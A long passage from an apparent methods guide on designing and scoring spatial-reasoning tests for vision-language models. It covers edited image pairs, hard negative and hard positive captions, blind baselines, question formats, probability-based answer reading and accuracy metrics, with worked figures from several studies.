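Zhou repaired the pairs with small workers by pasting the same cutouts at a larger size, usually about 11% of the image height, and adding a soft shadow under the feet. After the repair, 89% of these pairs passed. Since one fault caused three-quarters of the rejections, a tester using this method could save much of the work by inspecting a few dozen pairs before generating hundreds.

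The two accepted counts, 80 and 271, add up to 351, but Zhou gives the total as 355 in the same passage and uses it in the analysis without accounting for the other four pairs. The difference hardly affects the results. Whichever four far images are left out, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share of false alarms, 76.1%, would stay between 75.8% and 76.9%.

A more important flaw is that pasted objects can look wrong or be hard to recognise. The criteria require the worker to be the same size in both pictures, but they don't require that size to be right for the worker's distance from the camera. When Zhou asked Qwen whether a worker was visible, its answer was yes for 68.7% of the near images and only 54.6% of the far ones. Some of its correct SAFE answers may therefore have come from failing to detect the worker rather than from judging the distance.

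Zhou also assembled control sets, two of which address doubts about the edited pairs. The first is the set of cleaned backgrounds, the worker-free scenes mentioned earlier. The far image adds a worker to the background, and the near image only moves that worker. Comparing how these two changes affect a model's answers separates the influence of the worker's presence from that of the worker's position.

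Zhou argues that editing cannot explain a difference between the background and the far image, because both came from the same procedure. This argument holds for traces of removal but not for traces of pasting, since only the far image contains a pasted figure and, in the repaired pairs, a shadow. Comparing the near and far images avoids this problem.

The second control set has 140 unedited photographs, each showing both a worker and an excavator. People had marked 70 of them as showing a worker inside the excavator's operating radius. These were the only such cases among the 10,013 photographs, so a search alone would have provided little material. Zhou selected the other 70 from 654 photographs with both objects but no worker inside the radius.

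The unedited photographs differ in viewpoint, crowding and other ways, so they cannot isolate the effect of distance. But they have no editing traces, and people labelled them by judgement rather than by a measured distance in the picture. Qwen answered HAZARD for 62 of the 70 safe unedited photographs, so strange-looking edits are unlikely to be the main reason for its false alarms.

### Changing only the caption

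Changing "left" to "right" in a caption leaves the image unchanged and takes almost no effort. The difficulty is that the new caption must be false without sounding less likely than the true one.

Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023) generated false captions automatically for Hard Negative Captions (*HNC*), a collection intended mainly for training. They used scene graphs, which are human-made records of the objects in a photograph, their properties and their relations. The software uses a template to turn a record into a true caption, such as "The bowl is to the left of the cat", then replaces one part of it, for example changing "left" to "right". When it replaces an object, it uses another from the same scene, so the false caption still names things that are present.

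Scene graphs are incomplete, so the bowl may be to the left of the plate even if nobody recorded it. Dönmez and colleagues therefore checked the positions of the objects' bounding boxes before accepting a replacement relation as false. They also removed captions that could refer to several objects, such as "the sheep that is to the right of the sheep", and captions about things that cover much of the picture, such as grass.

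The procedure produced more than 16 million training captions, but the researchers did not trust it for their final test. Instead, 19 people wrote 3,201 captions for 100 images, and another group checked the captions.

The typical flaw is that a caption's wording can reveal whether it is true. Careless replacements produced captions about a purple dog, which a model can reject without seeing the picture. With loose rules for choosing replacements, a text-only language model could tell true captions from false ones about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stricter rules reduced this to about 58%.

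*VISLA Benchmark* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) gives each image two true captions and one false one. In one example, the true captions describe a white horse pulling a trolley behind it and a trolley being pulled by a white horse in front of it. The false caption keeps most of the first true caption's words but puts the trolley in front of the horse. The second true caption is a *hard positive*, a reworded or altered item for which the statement is still true. A model passes only if it ranks the false caption below both true ones. An encoder that mainly compares words will tend to fail when it compares the captions with each other, because the false caption shares more words with the first true caption than the second true caption does.

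For the 640 spatial items, the researchers started with captions from *Visual Spatial Reasoning*. They looked for two captions of the same image that named the objects in opposite orders, such as "The cat is in the basket" and "The basket contains the cat". To find a false caption, they ranked captions from the whole collection by the number of words shared with the true one and took the top three as candidates. At least one of four experts then reviewed each item, and most items needed editing. For another 973 items, which cover meaning more generally, a language model wrote and checked the second true caption, and a person made the final choice.

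Changing only the caption cannot show whether a model responds to a change in the picture. A model that always picks "on" over "under" will choose the correct caption for every photograph of a cup on a table without using the image. The tester can expose this by adding a photograph of the cup under the table, with the same two captions. What'sUp and RocketScience both provide such matching images.

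### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what the tester wants to learn, and a test may need more than one. For example, Zhou's edited pairs isolate the effect of distance, while the unedited photographs show whether the same errors occur in ordinary pictures.

| Method | What stays the same | Typical flaw | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search annotated photographs | Kinds of object | Scenes differ in many other ways | How often is the model wrong on everyday photographs? |
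| Ask people to fool a program | Balance of true and false statements for each spatial word | Debatable statements | Can the model handle cases that names and rough positions do not give away? |
| Stage photographs | Objects, camera and lighting | Few kinds of scene | Does the answer change when a real object moves? |
| Mirror a photograph | Everything except left and right | Preference for the unflipped original | Can the model tell left from right? |
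| Rotate pasted objects | Objects, background and the distance between them | Unnatural pictures | Can the model tell directions apart when nothing else varies? |
| Render scenes | Any property the tester chooses | Gap between rendered and real images | Which change in position or viewpoint alters the answer? |
| Edit photographs | Real background and the moved object's appearance | Editing traces and wrong sizes | Does position affect the answer in the setting where people will use the model? |
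| Change only the caption | The whole picture | Wording that reveals the answer, or a "false" caption that is true | Can the model choose the correct description of a given picture? |

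## Checking that the test cannot be passed by another shortcut

Hard negatives expose a model that answers "yes" whenever it finds both objects, but a model might still pass the test by using another shortcut. It might rely on cups rarely being under tables, respond to signs that someone has flipped the photograph, or reject any caption whose wording looks altered. The easiest check needs only the captions, so a builder can run it before taking any photographs.

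### Asking the questions without the pictures

A *blind baseline* is the score of a model that is given the text but not the image. If half the captions are true, guessing gives about 50%, and a score clearly above that means the model can infer some answers from the wording alone. The usual cause is implausible false captions, such as "the table is on the cup".

This flaw affected several well-known tests. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* names VALSE, SpatialEval and Visual Genome Relation as tests that a language model can largely solve without the images. Visual Genome Relation is Yuksekgonul and colleagues' test with captions such as "the dog is behind the tree". In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined new tests that asked models to pick the true caption from a set of similar ones. They found biases in all of them, and blind models outscored the best vision-language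 models of the time. Earlier builders had made false captions from templates, so Hsieh and colleagues had large language models write fluent, sensible ones, then refined the set to remove remaining biases. They also retested methods meant to improve models' grasp of such captions and found that the reported gains had been greatly overestimated.

A single blind run can miss some cues. *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) distinguishes shortcuts visible in one question from statistical regularities that appear only across many. Running a strong language model on the questions without the images can reveal the first kind. The builder can find the second kind by training a small text-only classifier on some of the captions and testing it on the rest. Dönmez and colleagues worked this way, retraining a language model each time they revised their caption rules.

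The builder should balance true and false statements for each spatial word and, where possible, for each pair of objects, because a test that is balanced only overall can still be passed by a shortcut. Suppose a test has 100 statements with "on", of which 80 are true, and 100 with "under", of which 20 are true. Half of all the statements are true, yet a program that accepts every "on" and rejects every "under" scores 80%. Small tests also need some allowance for luck. Guessing usually scores between 45% and 55% on 400 balanced questions, but between 40% and 60% on 100.

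Even when people write the captions, a model can sometimes guess the answer from the text alone. Dönmez and colleagues tested their models on the hand-written captions with the image information set to zero, and the models still gained about three percentage points on captions that stated a number of objects. A living room usually has one sofa, so a caption that mentions three is probably false.

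The most reliable remedy is to pair the pictures. If a model has to choose which of two photographs fits "the cup is on the table", the text is the same for both, so a blind model, which sees only the text, has to guess. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou point out that this makes the blind baseline exactly 50%. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* has no such pairs, so Mostajabdaveh and Zhou measured its blind baseline for left and right, which was 50.1%.

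TopoPerception, which tests whether models perceive the overall structure of a picture, removes the text cue by asking the same question, with the same five options, about every picture. Two of the options are never correct, so a score near 20% suggests guessing among all five, while a score near 33% suggests guessing among the three that do occur. A spatial test could similarly ask "Is the cup on the table?" about every image, but it would then measure only one relation between one pair of objects.

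### Replacing the picture

A low blind baseline shows that the builder's baseline model can't reliably answer the questions from the text alone, but it doesn't show that the model under test uses the picture. The tester can check this by giving that model the same questions with the picture replaced.

*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1,047 questions that asked the model to choose which of two opposite directions described one object's position relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. The replacement images included a plain grey image, a scrambled version of the original, and an ordinary photograph from another question about the same pair of directions. The table gives balanced accuracy, which here is the average of the model's accuracy on each direction, so always choosing the same direction scores 50%.

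| Directions | Correct picture | Grey image | Scrambled picture | Photograph from another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82.6% | 50.7% | 54.1% | 50.7% |
| Above or below | 69.8% | 70.3% | 60.5% | 68.6% |
| Front or back | 31.6% | 46.3% | 48.9% | 45.7% |

The left-right questions work as intended, because the model's score falls to about chance without the correct picture. On the above-below questions, the model does equally well when a grey rectangle replaces the picture, so its 70% score is not evidence that it can judge which object is higher.

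Liao and colleagues attribute the above-below result to the model's tendency to answer "above", estimating that it got about 99% of the "above" questions right and only 40% of the "below" ones. This tendency cannot be the whole explanation, because always answering "above" would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. The model reached 70% without a picture, so it must have used information in the questions, probably the names of the objects. A ceiling lamp, for instance, is nearly always above a table. The test is therefore partly at fault, and its builder could correct this by adding pairs of objects that occur in either arrangement.

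On front and back, the model did worse with the correct picture than without it. Asking which object was closer to the camera made little difference, and the model got 32.7% correct. Liao and colleagues conclude that the model picks up a real depth cue and applies it backwards, and they report the same pattern in most of the other capable models they tested. Reversed labels would also produce a below-chance score that rises when the picture is removed, so a test builder who sees this pattern should check the labels first.

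The other photograph from a minimal pair is a better replacement than a grey rectangle or a photograph from another question, because it contains the same objects and the answer should reverse. A grey rectangle is unlike ordinary photographs, and a model may respond to it oddly. A photograph from another question avoids this problem, but in a yes-or-no test it will usually lack the cup or the table, which makes "no" the correct answer.

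The tester should also check how often each answer is correct, since a model without a picture may give the same answer every time. If "no" is correct for 70 of 100 questions, always answering "no" scores 70%, so the score to beat is the share of the most common answer. Multiple-choice questions have the same weakness if the correct option is always in the same place. RocketScience puts the correct option first in half of its questions and second in the other half.

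### Looking for traces of flipping, editing and camera angle

Pairing the pictures protects against cues in the text, but the pictures may differ in some way other than the relation, most clearly when one is a mirror image of the other. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained a simple classifier on the vectors from each of their ten encoders, and it told a photograph from its mirror image at least 99% of the time. A flipped picture is therefore easy to detect from the encoders' vectors.

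A *wrong-caption control* checks for shortcuts by repeating each comparison of a photograph and its flipped copy with the opposite caption. An encoder that judged the relation perfectly would choose the original photograph 100% of the time with the right caption and 0% with the opposite one.

For "above" and "below", CLIP ViT-B/16 chose the original photograph 68.9% of the time with the right caption and 66.0% of the time with the opposite caption. The caption made a difference of only 2.9 percentage points out of a possible 100. Most of the model's apparent ability to tell above from below was a preference for photographs that were the right way up, which is expected because upside-down rooms are rare.

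The control also explains scores below chance. On left and right, the largest SigLIP 2 encoder chose the original image only 35.0% of the time, both with the original caption and with its opposite. It therefore favoured the mirrored copies whatever the caption said, so its low score does not show that it had learned the two words the wrong way round. For all ten encoders, the effect of the caption on left-right choices was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

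Encoders can favour certain captions in the same way. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou had them choose between two captions for one photograph, some got 99% of one class right and 7% of the other. Such an encoder is choosing nearly the same caption every time, though its 53% average could be mistaken for weak ability. Reporting accuracy separately for each class exposes this bias, and comparing two photographs under one caption cancels it out.

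Another version of the control replaces the object names with those from a different item. With the largest SigLIP 2 encoder, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's own method for recovering positions scored 99.0% on What'sUp with the correct names and 87.5% with the replacements. Only the 11.5-point difference clearly depends on having the right names. Across the ten encoders, this difference ranged from 10.8 to 22.5 points.

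Edited pictures need a similar comparison. Zhou edited both pictures in each pair of building-site scenes. A test designer who cannot do this can add edited pictures in which the relation still holds, such as one with the cup moved to another part of the table. A model that rejects these is probably responding to the editing.

Camera angle can be a subtler shortcut in staged photographs. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* acknowledges that the angle sometimes shifts slightly between the two pictures in a pair, and that a model might use this shift instead of the objects' positions. A tripod, as used for What'sUp, largely prevents the problem. Without one, the photographer can shoot each arrangement from several angles so that the angle doesn't predict the answer.

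### Adding rewordings that are still true

A test with no detectable cues can still mislead if the model was trained on negatives of the same form. If every altered caption in its training data was false, the model could learn to reject altered captions without learning what the alterations mean. Hard negatives cannot expose this shortcut, because rejecting them is correct.

Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues tested for such a shortcut in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) by adding hard positives. They gave each of 56,191 images an original caption, a hard negative and a hard positive. For the caption "cutting board next to pan", the hard negative changes "next to" to "far from", and the hard positive changes it to "near". They made about half of the items by replacing a word or phrase like this, using a fixed list of hand-written substitutes for 14 relations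 and 24 attributes, and the rest by changing the word order. For example, "the crouched cat and the open door" has the hard positive "the open door and the crouched cat" and the hard negative "the open cat and the crouched door".

The usual test requires the model to score the original caption above the hard negative. The stricter test requires it to score both true captions above the hard negative. Kamath and colleagues also counted how often a model put one true caption above the hard negative and the other below, which they call brittleness. These are the results for the items with a replaced word or phrase:

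| Model | Original caption beats the hard negative | Both true captions beat it | Only one true caption beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 21.5% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| CLIP trained by Kamath and colleagues on hard negatives | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| CLIP trained by Kamath and colleagues on hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
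| People | 97% | 97% | 0% |

Other researchers made NegCLIP and DAC-LLM by training CLIP further on hard negatives. The negatives had shuffled words for NegCLIP and replaced words for DAC-LLM, which was also trained on several generated descriptions of each image. DAC-LLM beats CLIP by 26 points on the usual test but by only 2.1 points on the stricter one.

A model that guesses loses 16.7 points between the two tests because it has to beat the hard negative twice. CLIP's loss of 14.9 points is therefore weak evidence of special trouble with hard positives, but DAC-LLM's loss of 38.7 points is far more than this effect can explain. DAC-LLM's average matching scores also suggest trouble with hard positives. They were 0.160 for the original captions, 0.134 for the hard negatives and 0.131 for the hard positives, so the true rewordings scored slightly lower than the false ones.

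Kamath and colleagues argue that the training rewards this. If every change to a caption makes it false, detecting a change is enough to get the right answer. They tested seven models that others had trained on hard negatives, each on both kinds of item, and brittleness was higher than CLIP's in 10 of the 14 comparisons. On the replaced-word items, five of the seven models still beat CLIP on the stricter test. Training on hard negatives often helped, but much less than the usual test suggested. The items cover colours, materials and actions as well as spatial relations, so the figures do not measure spatial ability alone.

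To address this, Kamath and colleagues had a language model write a hard positive for each of 591,753 captions, then trained on these along with the original captions and an equal number of hard negatives. This model had the lowest brittleness in the table and the highest score on the stricter test, though its score of 58.0% was still far below that of people. Training on hard positives without hard negatives worked poorly, because a model can then learn that changes to a caption never matter.

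Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Blueprints*, found that during training their vision-language model sometimes memorised the answer to a question and kept giving it after the picture had changed. At other times, it memorised the picture and ignored a change in the question. They added training examples in which changing the picture or the question changes the correct answer. By the reasoning of Kamath and colleagues, such training should also include changes that leave the answer the same.

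Training encoders on hard negatives has helped little with left and right in particular. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained CLIP further in three ways, including one with negatives like NegCLIP's, but the resulting models still chose the correct What'sUp photograph only 48.5 to 51.5% of the time. They cite an earlier study in which training on left-right swaps raised accuracy on Visual Genome Relation from 49% to 56 or 57%. On RocketScience, whose pictures were new, NegCLIP matched both images and both captions correctly in 1% of groups, compared with 17% for guessing.

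A test builder can easily add hard positives to a spatial test by reversing the wording. For a picture of a cup on a table, "the table is under the cup" is still true. It also helps to check whether a model has trained on negatives made the same way as the test's and, if it has, to include some made by another method.

### Having people take the test

If people cannot answer the questions, a model's errors are weak evidence about its spatial ability. For a fair comparison, people should see the same picture and wording as the model, without the label. In the RocketScience evaluation, four people with no formal training in linguistics answered the questions. Each person saw only one of the four questions from any group, because people remember earlier answers. The pictures were 600 pixels square, smaller than the 1,024-pixel versions prepared for the models, so the people had no advantage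 in detail.

People got 98.5% of the questions right, and all four questions right in 95% of the groups. These figures are consistent, since four answers that each have a 98.5% chance of being correct will all be correct about 94% of the time. The comparison with a model's group score should therefore use 95%, not 98.5%. The human group score ranged from 92% for order to 100% for proximity, except in a very small category about absolute position, where it was 80%.

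Human errors also help to locate wrong labels, which matter more as models improve. Suppose that 10 of 200 hard negatives are mislabelled because the stated relation holds. A model that judges every picture correctly will appear to raise 10 false alarms. Wrong labels hardly matter for a weak model with 60 genuine errors, but they account for most of the reported errors of a strong model with only four.

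The builder should review every item on which people or several strong models disagree with the label, along with a random sample of the items on which everyone agrees. Reviewing only the disagreements skews the test in the models' favour, because it removes labels that count against them and leaves wrong labels that match their answers.

### Checking for old images and questions

A model may also have seen the test's photographs or questions during training. New statements about old photographs are safer than published questions with their labels, because a model that has seen a photograph has not necessarily seen the answer.

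*Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* gives a formula for a test's difficulty at release, which later leaks cannot change:

difficulty = (1 − best score at release) ÷ (1 − score from guessing)

A difficulty of 1 means that the best model did no better than guessing, and 0 means that it got everything right. For RocketScience, the best model that answered without step-by-step reasoning had a group score of 24%, compared with 17% for guessing, which gives a difficulty of 0.76 ÷ 0.83 = 0.92. The measure leaves out models that reason step by step. The best of those scored 89% in the same study, and including it would reduce the difficulty to 0.13. The measure also cannot show whether a later model has seen the test.

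To check for leakage, the builder can make a second, private set to the same design and compare a model's scores on the two. A clearly higher score on the published set suggests leakage, if people find both sets equally easy. This check is easy to repeat with generated pictures. Zhou and colleagues produce theirs from random branching patterns on a grid, and the number of possible pictures grows so fast with grid size that a model could not memorise those on larger grids. Photographs take more work, but a few dozen new pairs taken with a phone and a tripod would be enough to reveal a large difference.

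## Putting the question to the model and reading its answer

Given a photograph of a cup on the floor under a table, a tester can ask whether the cup is on the table, offer two captions to choose between, or simply ask where the cup is. The same model can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Each common format leaves a different way to score well without judging the relation:

| Format | Example | How a model can score without judging the relation |
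|---|---|---|
| Yes or no about one image | Is the cup on the table? | Answer "yes" whenever both objects are present, if the test has few hard negatives |
| Choice between two captions | Is the cup on the table or under it? | Choose the likelier caption without using the picture |
| Choice between two images | Which photograph shows the cup on the table? | Prefer the unflipped or unedited photograph |
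| Multiple choice | Is the cup on, under, left of or right of the table? | Guess, rule out odd options or favour one position in the list |
| Open answer | Where is the cup? | Give a vague answer that is true, such as "near the table" |
| Ranking a pool | Find a cup on a table among 1,000 photographs | Rank by objects alone, if few of the photographs show both |

### What a forced choice hides

A forced-choice test, in which a model must pick one of two captions or images, hides any tendency to answer "yes". Suppose a model puts the chance that the cup is on the table at 90% for a photograph where it is, and at 80% for one where the cup is on the floor. The model should pick the right photograph when asked which one fits the statement, but it will answer "yes" to both when asked about each separately, and its "yes" to the second is a false alarm.

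Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, found this tendency using computer-generated scenes of two objects side by side on a table. They asked three open models whether statements about left and right were true or false. On average, the models correctly judged 88% of the true statements but only 66% of the false ones. The weakest model, InstructBLIP, correctly judged 73% of the true statements and 23% of the false ones.

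*VaPR* (2025) reports that versions of LLaVA-v1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on a test with paired questions and images, even where "no" was correct. After further training intended to improve their visual reasoning, the models leaned towards "no". A tester therefore has to measure each model's tendency to favour one answer over the other.

The right format depends on what the system will do. A search engine only has to rank the right photograph above the wrong ones, so a forced choice suits it, but a site alarm needs a yes-or-no test.

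### RocketScience's four questions

*Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* turns each group of two photographs and two captions into four questions. The captions might be "a chair to the left of a table" and "a table to the left of a chair", each with a matching photograph.

| What the model receives | What it chooses | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 and both captions | A caption | 1 |
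| Photograph 2 and both captions | A caption | 2 |
| Caption 1 and both photographs | A photograph | 1 |
| Caption 2 and both photographs | A photograph | 2 |

A model that always answers "1" or always answers "2" gets two of the four questions right. A model that always prefers the more plausible caption or the unflipped photograph gets one question right and its counterpart wrong. The group score requires all four answers to be correct, so a model has to change its choice when the picture or the caption changes.

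All four questions are forced choices, so they cannot show whether a model would accept a false caption presented alone. A builder can check this with the same material by asking a yes-or-no question about each of the four photograph-caption pairs.

### Reading the answer from text or from probabilities

The simplest way to read an answer is to search the model's written response for "yes" or "no". This works with any model and matches what a user would see, but it ignores how confident the model is in its answer.

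With open models, the tester can also read the probabilities behind the text. A vision-language model writes in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester can use these to calculate a score:

S = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If S is above zero, "yes" is more probable than "no", so zero is the natural threshold. For example, if P(yes) is 0.6 and P(no) is 0.3, S is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The remaining 0.1 is the probability of all other replies. Recording this remainder is useful because S can be well above or below zero even when the model is most likely to reply with something other than "yes" or "no".

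Some answers take several tokens. In Zhou's study of workers and excavators, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote SAFE as one token but HAZARD as three: HA, Z and ARD. The probability of the whole word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the pieces before it, so the logarithms add up:

log P(HAZARD) = log P(HA) + log P(Z after HA) + log P(ARD after HAZ)

Here the extra tokens hardly mattered, because after HA the model was almost certain to continue with Z and ARD. They would matter if two possible answers began with the same token. Longer answers can also score lower, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. A comparison between "left" and "in front of" could therefore favour "left" because it is shorter, regardless of what the picture shows.

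For Qwen, the generated word matched the sign of S on 702 of 710 images. The published counts imply that in all eight disagreements the model wrote HAZARD while S favoured SAFE. Seven of the eight images showed a distant worker, so the false-alarm rate was 76.1% based on the generated word and 74.1% based on S. The gap is small, but a tester comparing two models should use the same method to read both models' answers.

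Probabilities are most useful when the written answers never change. InternVL3.5-8B wrote HAZARD for all 710 images, but Zhou also compared the scores for the opening tokens of HAZARD and SAFE, which showed that the worker's position did affect the model. The margin in favour of HAZARD averaged 9.06 with a nearby worker and 8.03 with a distant one, and it was higher for the nearby worker in 73.2% of pairs. This effect was far too small to bring the margin below zero.

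### Asking about the relation or about a judgement that depends on it

Answering "Is the worker inside the excavator's swing zone?" requires judging a spatial relation, while answering "Is there a hazard?" also requires judging how much risk is acceptable. Missing a real danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm, so a careful person who is unsure of the distance might answer "no" to the first question and still report a hazard.

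Zhou's prompt combined the two, so a wrong HAZARD answer could mean either that the model misjudged the distance or that it was being cautious.

Something besides distance seems to have affected the replies, because both models answered HAZARD for some unedited photographs with only one of the two objects, where nobody could be too close to an excavator. Qwen did so for 34% of photographs with an excavator and no worker, or 23% after Zhou removed some doubtful images. InternVL did so for 92% of these, and for 52% of photographs with a worker and no excavator. The prompt's phrase "the visible worker" may have contributed when there was no worker, since it implies that there is one.

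A tester can distinguish between the two explanations by asking both questions about every image, in separate conversations so that one answer does not influence the other. If the model answers that the worker is outside the zone but still reports a hazard, the false alarm probably reflects caution. If it answers that a distant worker is inside the zone, it has made a spatial error. Asking the opposite question, "Is the worker outside the swing zone?", also helps, because a model that answers "yes" to both the inside and outside questions is not giving usable answers about the relation.

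### How much the wording matters

Khemlani and colleagues put eight types of question to the three models about the same 4,032 scenes, using only left and right. These are the results for five of them, as percentages of correct answers:

| Task | InstructBLIP | Llama 3.2 | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a statement is true or false | 50 | 86 | 95 |
| Pick a true statement from four | 16 | 86 | 84 |
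| Pick a false statement from four | 38 | 44 | 43 |
| Answer "Is A to the left of or to the right of B?" | 51 | 98 | 85 |
| Complete "A is to the ___ of B" | 52 | 74 | 84 |

In the tasks with four statements, two were true and two were false, so guessing would score 50%. Llama 3.2 looks nearly perfect on the either-or question but does worse than guessing when it has to pick a false statement. A preference for one word order explains part of this failure. In that task, 96% of the statements it chose named the right-hand object first, although such statements were true as often as false.

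The order of the options also affected scores. On the either-or question, the models averaged 88 to 89% when the correct direction came first and 66 to 70% when it came second. Llama 3.2 did well in either order, so the gap came from the other two models. All three models are old, and current ones may be less sensitive to wording, but the experiment is easy to repeat. If a model's score changes when the tester swaps "left of or right of" for "right of or left of", the tester should use both orders and report the average score and the gap between the two orders.

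### Multiple choice and open answers

In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) asked models the same 1,400 questions about real-world images both with four answer options and with none. The questions cover depth, size and navigation as well as relative position. Across 25 models, accuracy was 23 percentage points lower on average without the options.

It would be easy to conclude that the models had been exploiting the options, but people's accuracy fell by almost as much. Part of any such drop comes from guessing. Suppose someone knows the answers they gave correctly in the open form and guesses the rest when given four options. Their expected multiple-choice score is the open score plus a quarter of the remainder:

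| | Open answers | Multiple choice expected from guessing | Actual multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40.9% | 55.7% | 54.3% |
| InternVL3.5-72B | 23.4% | 42.5% | 54.9% |
| People | 64.9% | 73.7% | 87.6% |

Guessing could explain the whole difference between multiple-choice and open-answer scores for GPT-5-mini, but not for InternVL3.5-72B or for people. Options also show test-takers what kind of answer is wanted and let them rule some out, which is legitimate help for a person but possibly a shortcut for a model. InternVL3.5-72B scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on multiple choice but more than 17 points lower on open answers.

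Open answers are harder to mark. Wasi and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge, and it agreed with the majority of human markers on 88% of answers. That level of agreement is good enough to show a 23-point drop but is a weak basis for ranking two models a point or two apart. Khemlani and colleagues checked the object names in fill-in-the-blank answers against a list of acceptable alternatives, such as "cup" for "mug". They also accepted some full sentences that described the same arrangement in reverse.

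An instruction to be brief can cause errors. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) asked three models from the LLaVA family for one-word answers about left, right, front and behind. It counted "in front of" as correct because English speakers normally use that phrase. One model, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral, still answered "right" for all 1,500 images in which the correct answer was "front". This could be a spatial error, or the one-word limit could have kept the model from giving an answer that needs several words. Repeating the question without the limit would help to tell which.

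### Letting the model reason first

A tester can ask for an immediate answer or have the model write out its reasoning first. On RocketScience, asking GPT-4o to reason raised its group score from 19% to 51%. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the same request can lower accuracy.

Zhang gave eight open models 2,850 spatial questions with two options each. To get a direct answer, Zhang added "Answer: (" after the question and took the more probable option letter. To get a reasoned answer, Zhang had the model write up to 512 tokens of reasoning first, then read the letter in the same way. Reasoning clearly lowered the accuracy of six models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and raised that of one.

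The extra length did not cause the drop in accuracy. When Zhang replaced the reasoning with neutral text of the same length in a separate turn of the conversation, accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of the direct answers. But the position of the answer in the conversation can affect the score. When the neutral text came in the same turn as the answer, one model lost 9.3 points because the text shifted its preference between the option letters.

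The main problem was that the models relied on their written reasoning instead of the picture. Zhang took 151 photographs with left-right questions, kept each model's reasoning with the conclusion removed, and swapped the photograph for its mirror image, which reverses the correct answer. On a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the picture, seven models averaged 69.6 when answering directly and 3.4 with their reasoning held fixed. When that reasoning was false, the models almost always answered wrongly, although some reliance on their own reasoning is sensible.

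Models also sometimes answered wrongly after describing the image correctly. On tests with overlapping shapes, they got 29.5% of questions wrong when the question reversed the relation they had correctly written (for example, "Is K behind F?" after writing that F was in front of K), compared with 2.4% when the question repeated it.

These results do not justify banning reasoning. Much of the loss came from one set of artificial scenes, and without that set only three of the eight models did clearly worse with reasoning. On 767 questions from other benchmarks of natural images, none of the seven models tested did clearly better or worse. The scores of six frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, changed by less than two points on a difficult set of overlapping shapes. Zhang's explanation also fits GPT-4o's improvement, because reasoning helps when the relation a model writes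 down is more accurate than its direct answer. A tester should therefore run the test both with and without reasoning and save the written reasoning, which shows whether an error began with a false relation or with the final step.

### What to fix and report

The tester should settle the following before the main run, keep them the same for every model where possible, and publish them with the scores:

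- **Prompt:** the exact wording, the order of the options and any instructions about the form of the answer.
- **Image resolution:** the size of the files and any shrinking by the model's own software. In one of Zhou's later analyses, Qwen's false-alarm rate for distant workers was 88.2% instead of about 75%. That run used lower-resolution images and added an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, so either change could have been responsible.
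- **Sampling:** whether the model always takes the most probable token or chooses partly at random, and how many times the tester ran each question. The RocketScience team set the randomness to zero where it could, but commercial models can still vary between runs, and it ran each of them only once to save money.
- **Reasoning effort:** whether reasoning was on, at what setting and with what limit on length. Three of Zhang's six frontier models ran with reasoning off, and these three followed their own text over a contradicting picture, as the open models did.
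- **Unparseable answers:** how many replies were empty, cut off, refused or impossible to classify. Wasi and colleagues left three models out of the multiple-choice test because they refused too often.

If the marking program looks for "yes" and treats everything else as "no", it will count an empty or otherwise unparseable reply to a hard negative as a correct rejection. A model that often fails to answer would then appear good at spotting false relations. It is safer to count unparseable replies as wrong for both positives and negatives, and to report the number of such replies for each.

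## Counting right and wrong answers image by image

After reading the replies, the tester sorts them into true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Different summaries of those four counts can make the same model look good or useless. Zhou's 355 pairs of edited building-site scenes make a good example, with HAZARD counting as "yes" and SAFE as "no". Using the probabilities that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the two answers, Zhou obtained these counts:

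| | HAZARD | SAFE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker near | 300 true positives | 55 false negatives | 355 |
| Worker far | 263 false positives | 92 true negatives | 355 |
| Total | 563 | 147 | 710 |

The usual measures all follow from this table. TP, FN, FP and TN stand for the four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 300 ÷ 355 = 84.5% |
| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 92 ÷ 355 = 25.9% |
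| False-alarm rate | FP ÷ (TN + FP) | 263 ÷ 355 = 74.1% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all images | 392 ÷ 710 = 55.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2 | 55.2% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 300 ÷ 563 = 53.3% |
| F1 | 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) | 600 ÷ 918 = 65.4% |
| Yes rate | (TP + FP) ÷ all images | 563 ÷ 710 = 79.3% |

Sensitivity and specificity are informative only together, because a model that always answers HAZARD has a sensitivity of 100% and one that always answers SAFE has a specificity of 100%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50%, so Qwen's 55.2% is only slightly better than the score of a model that ignores the picture.

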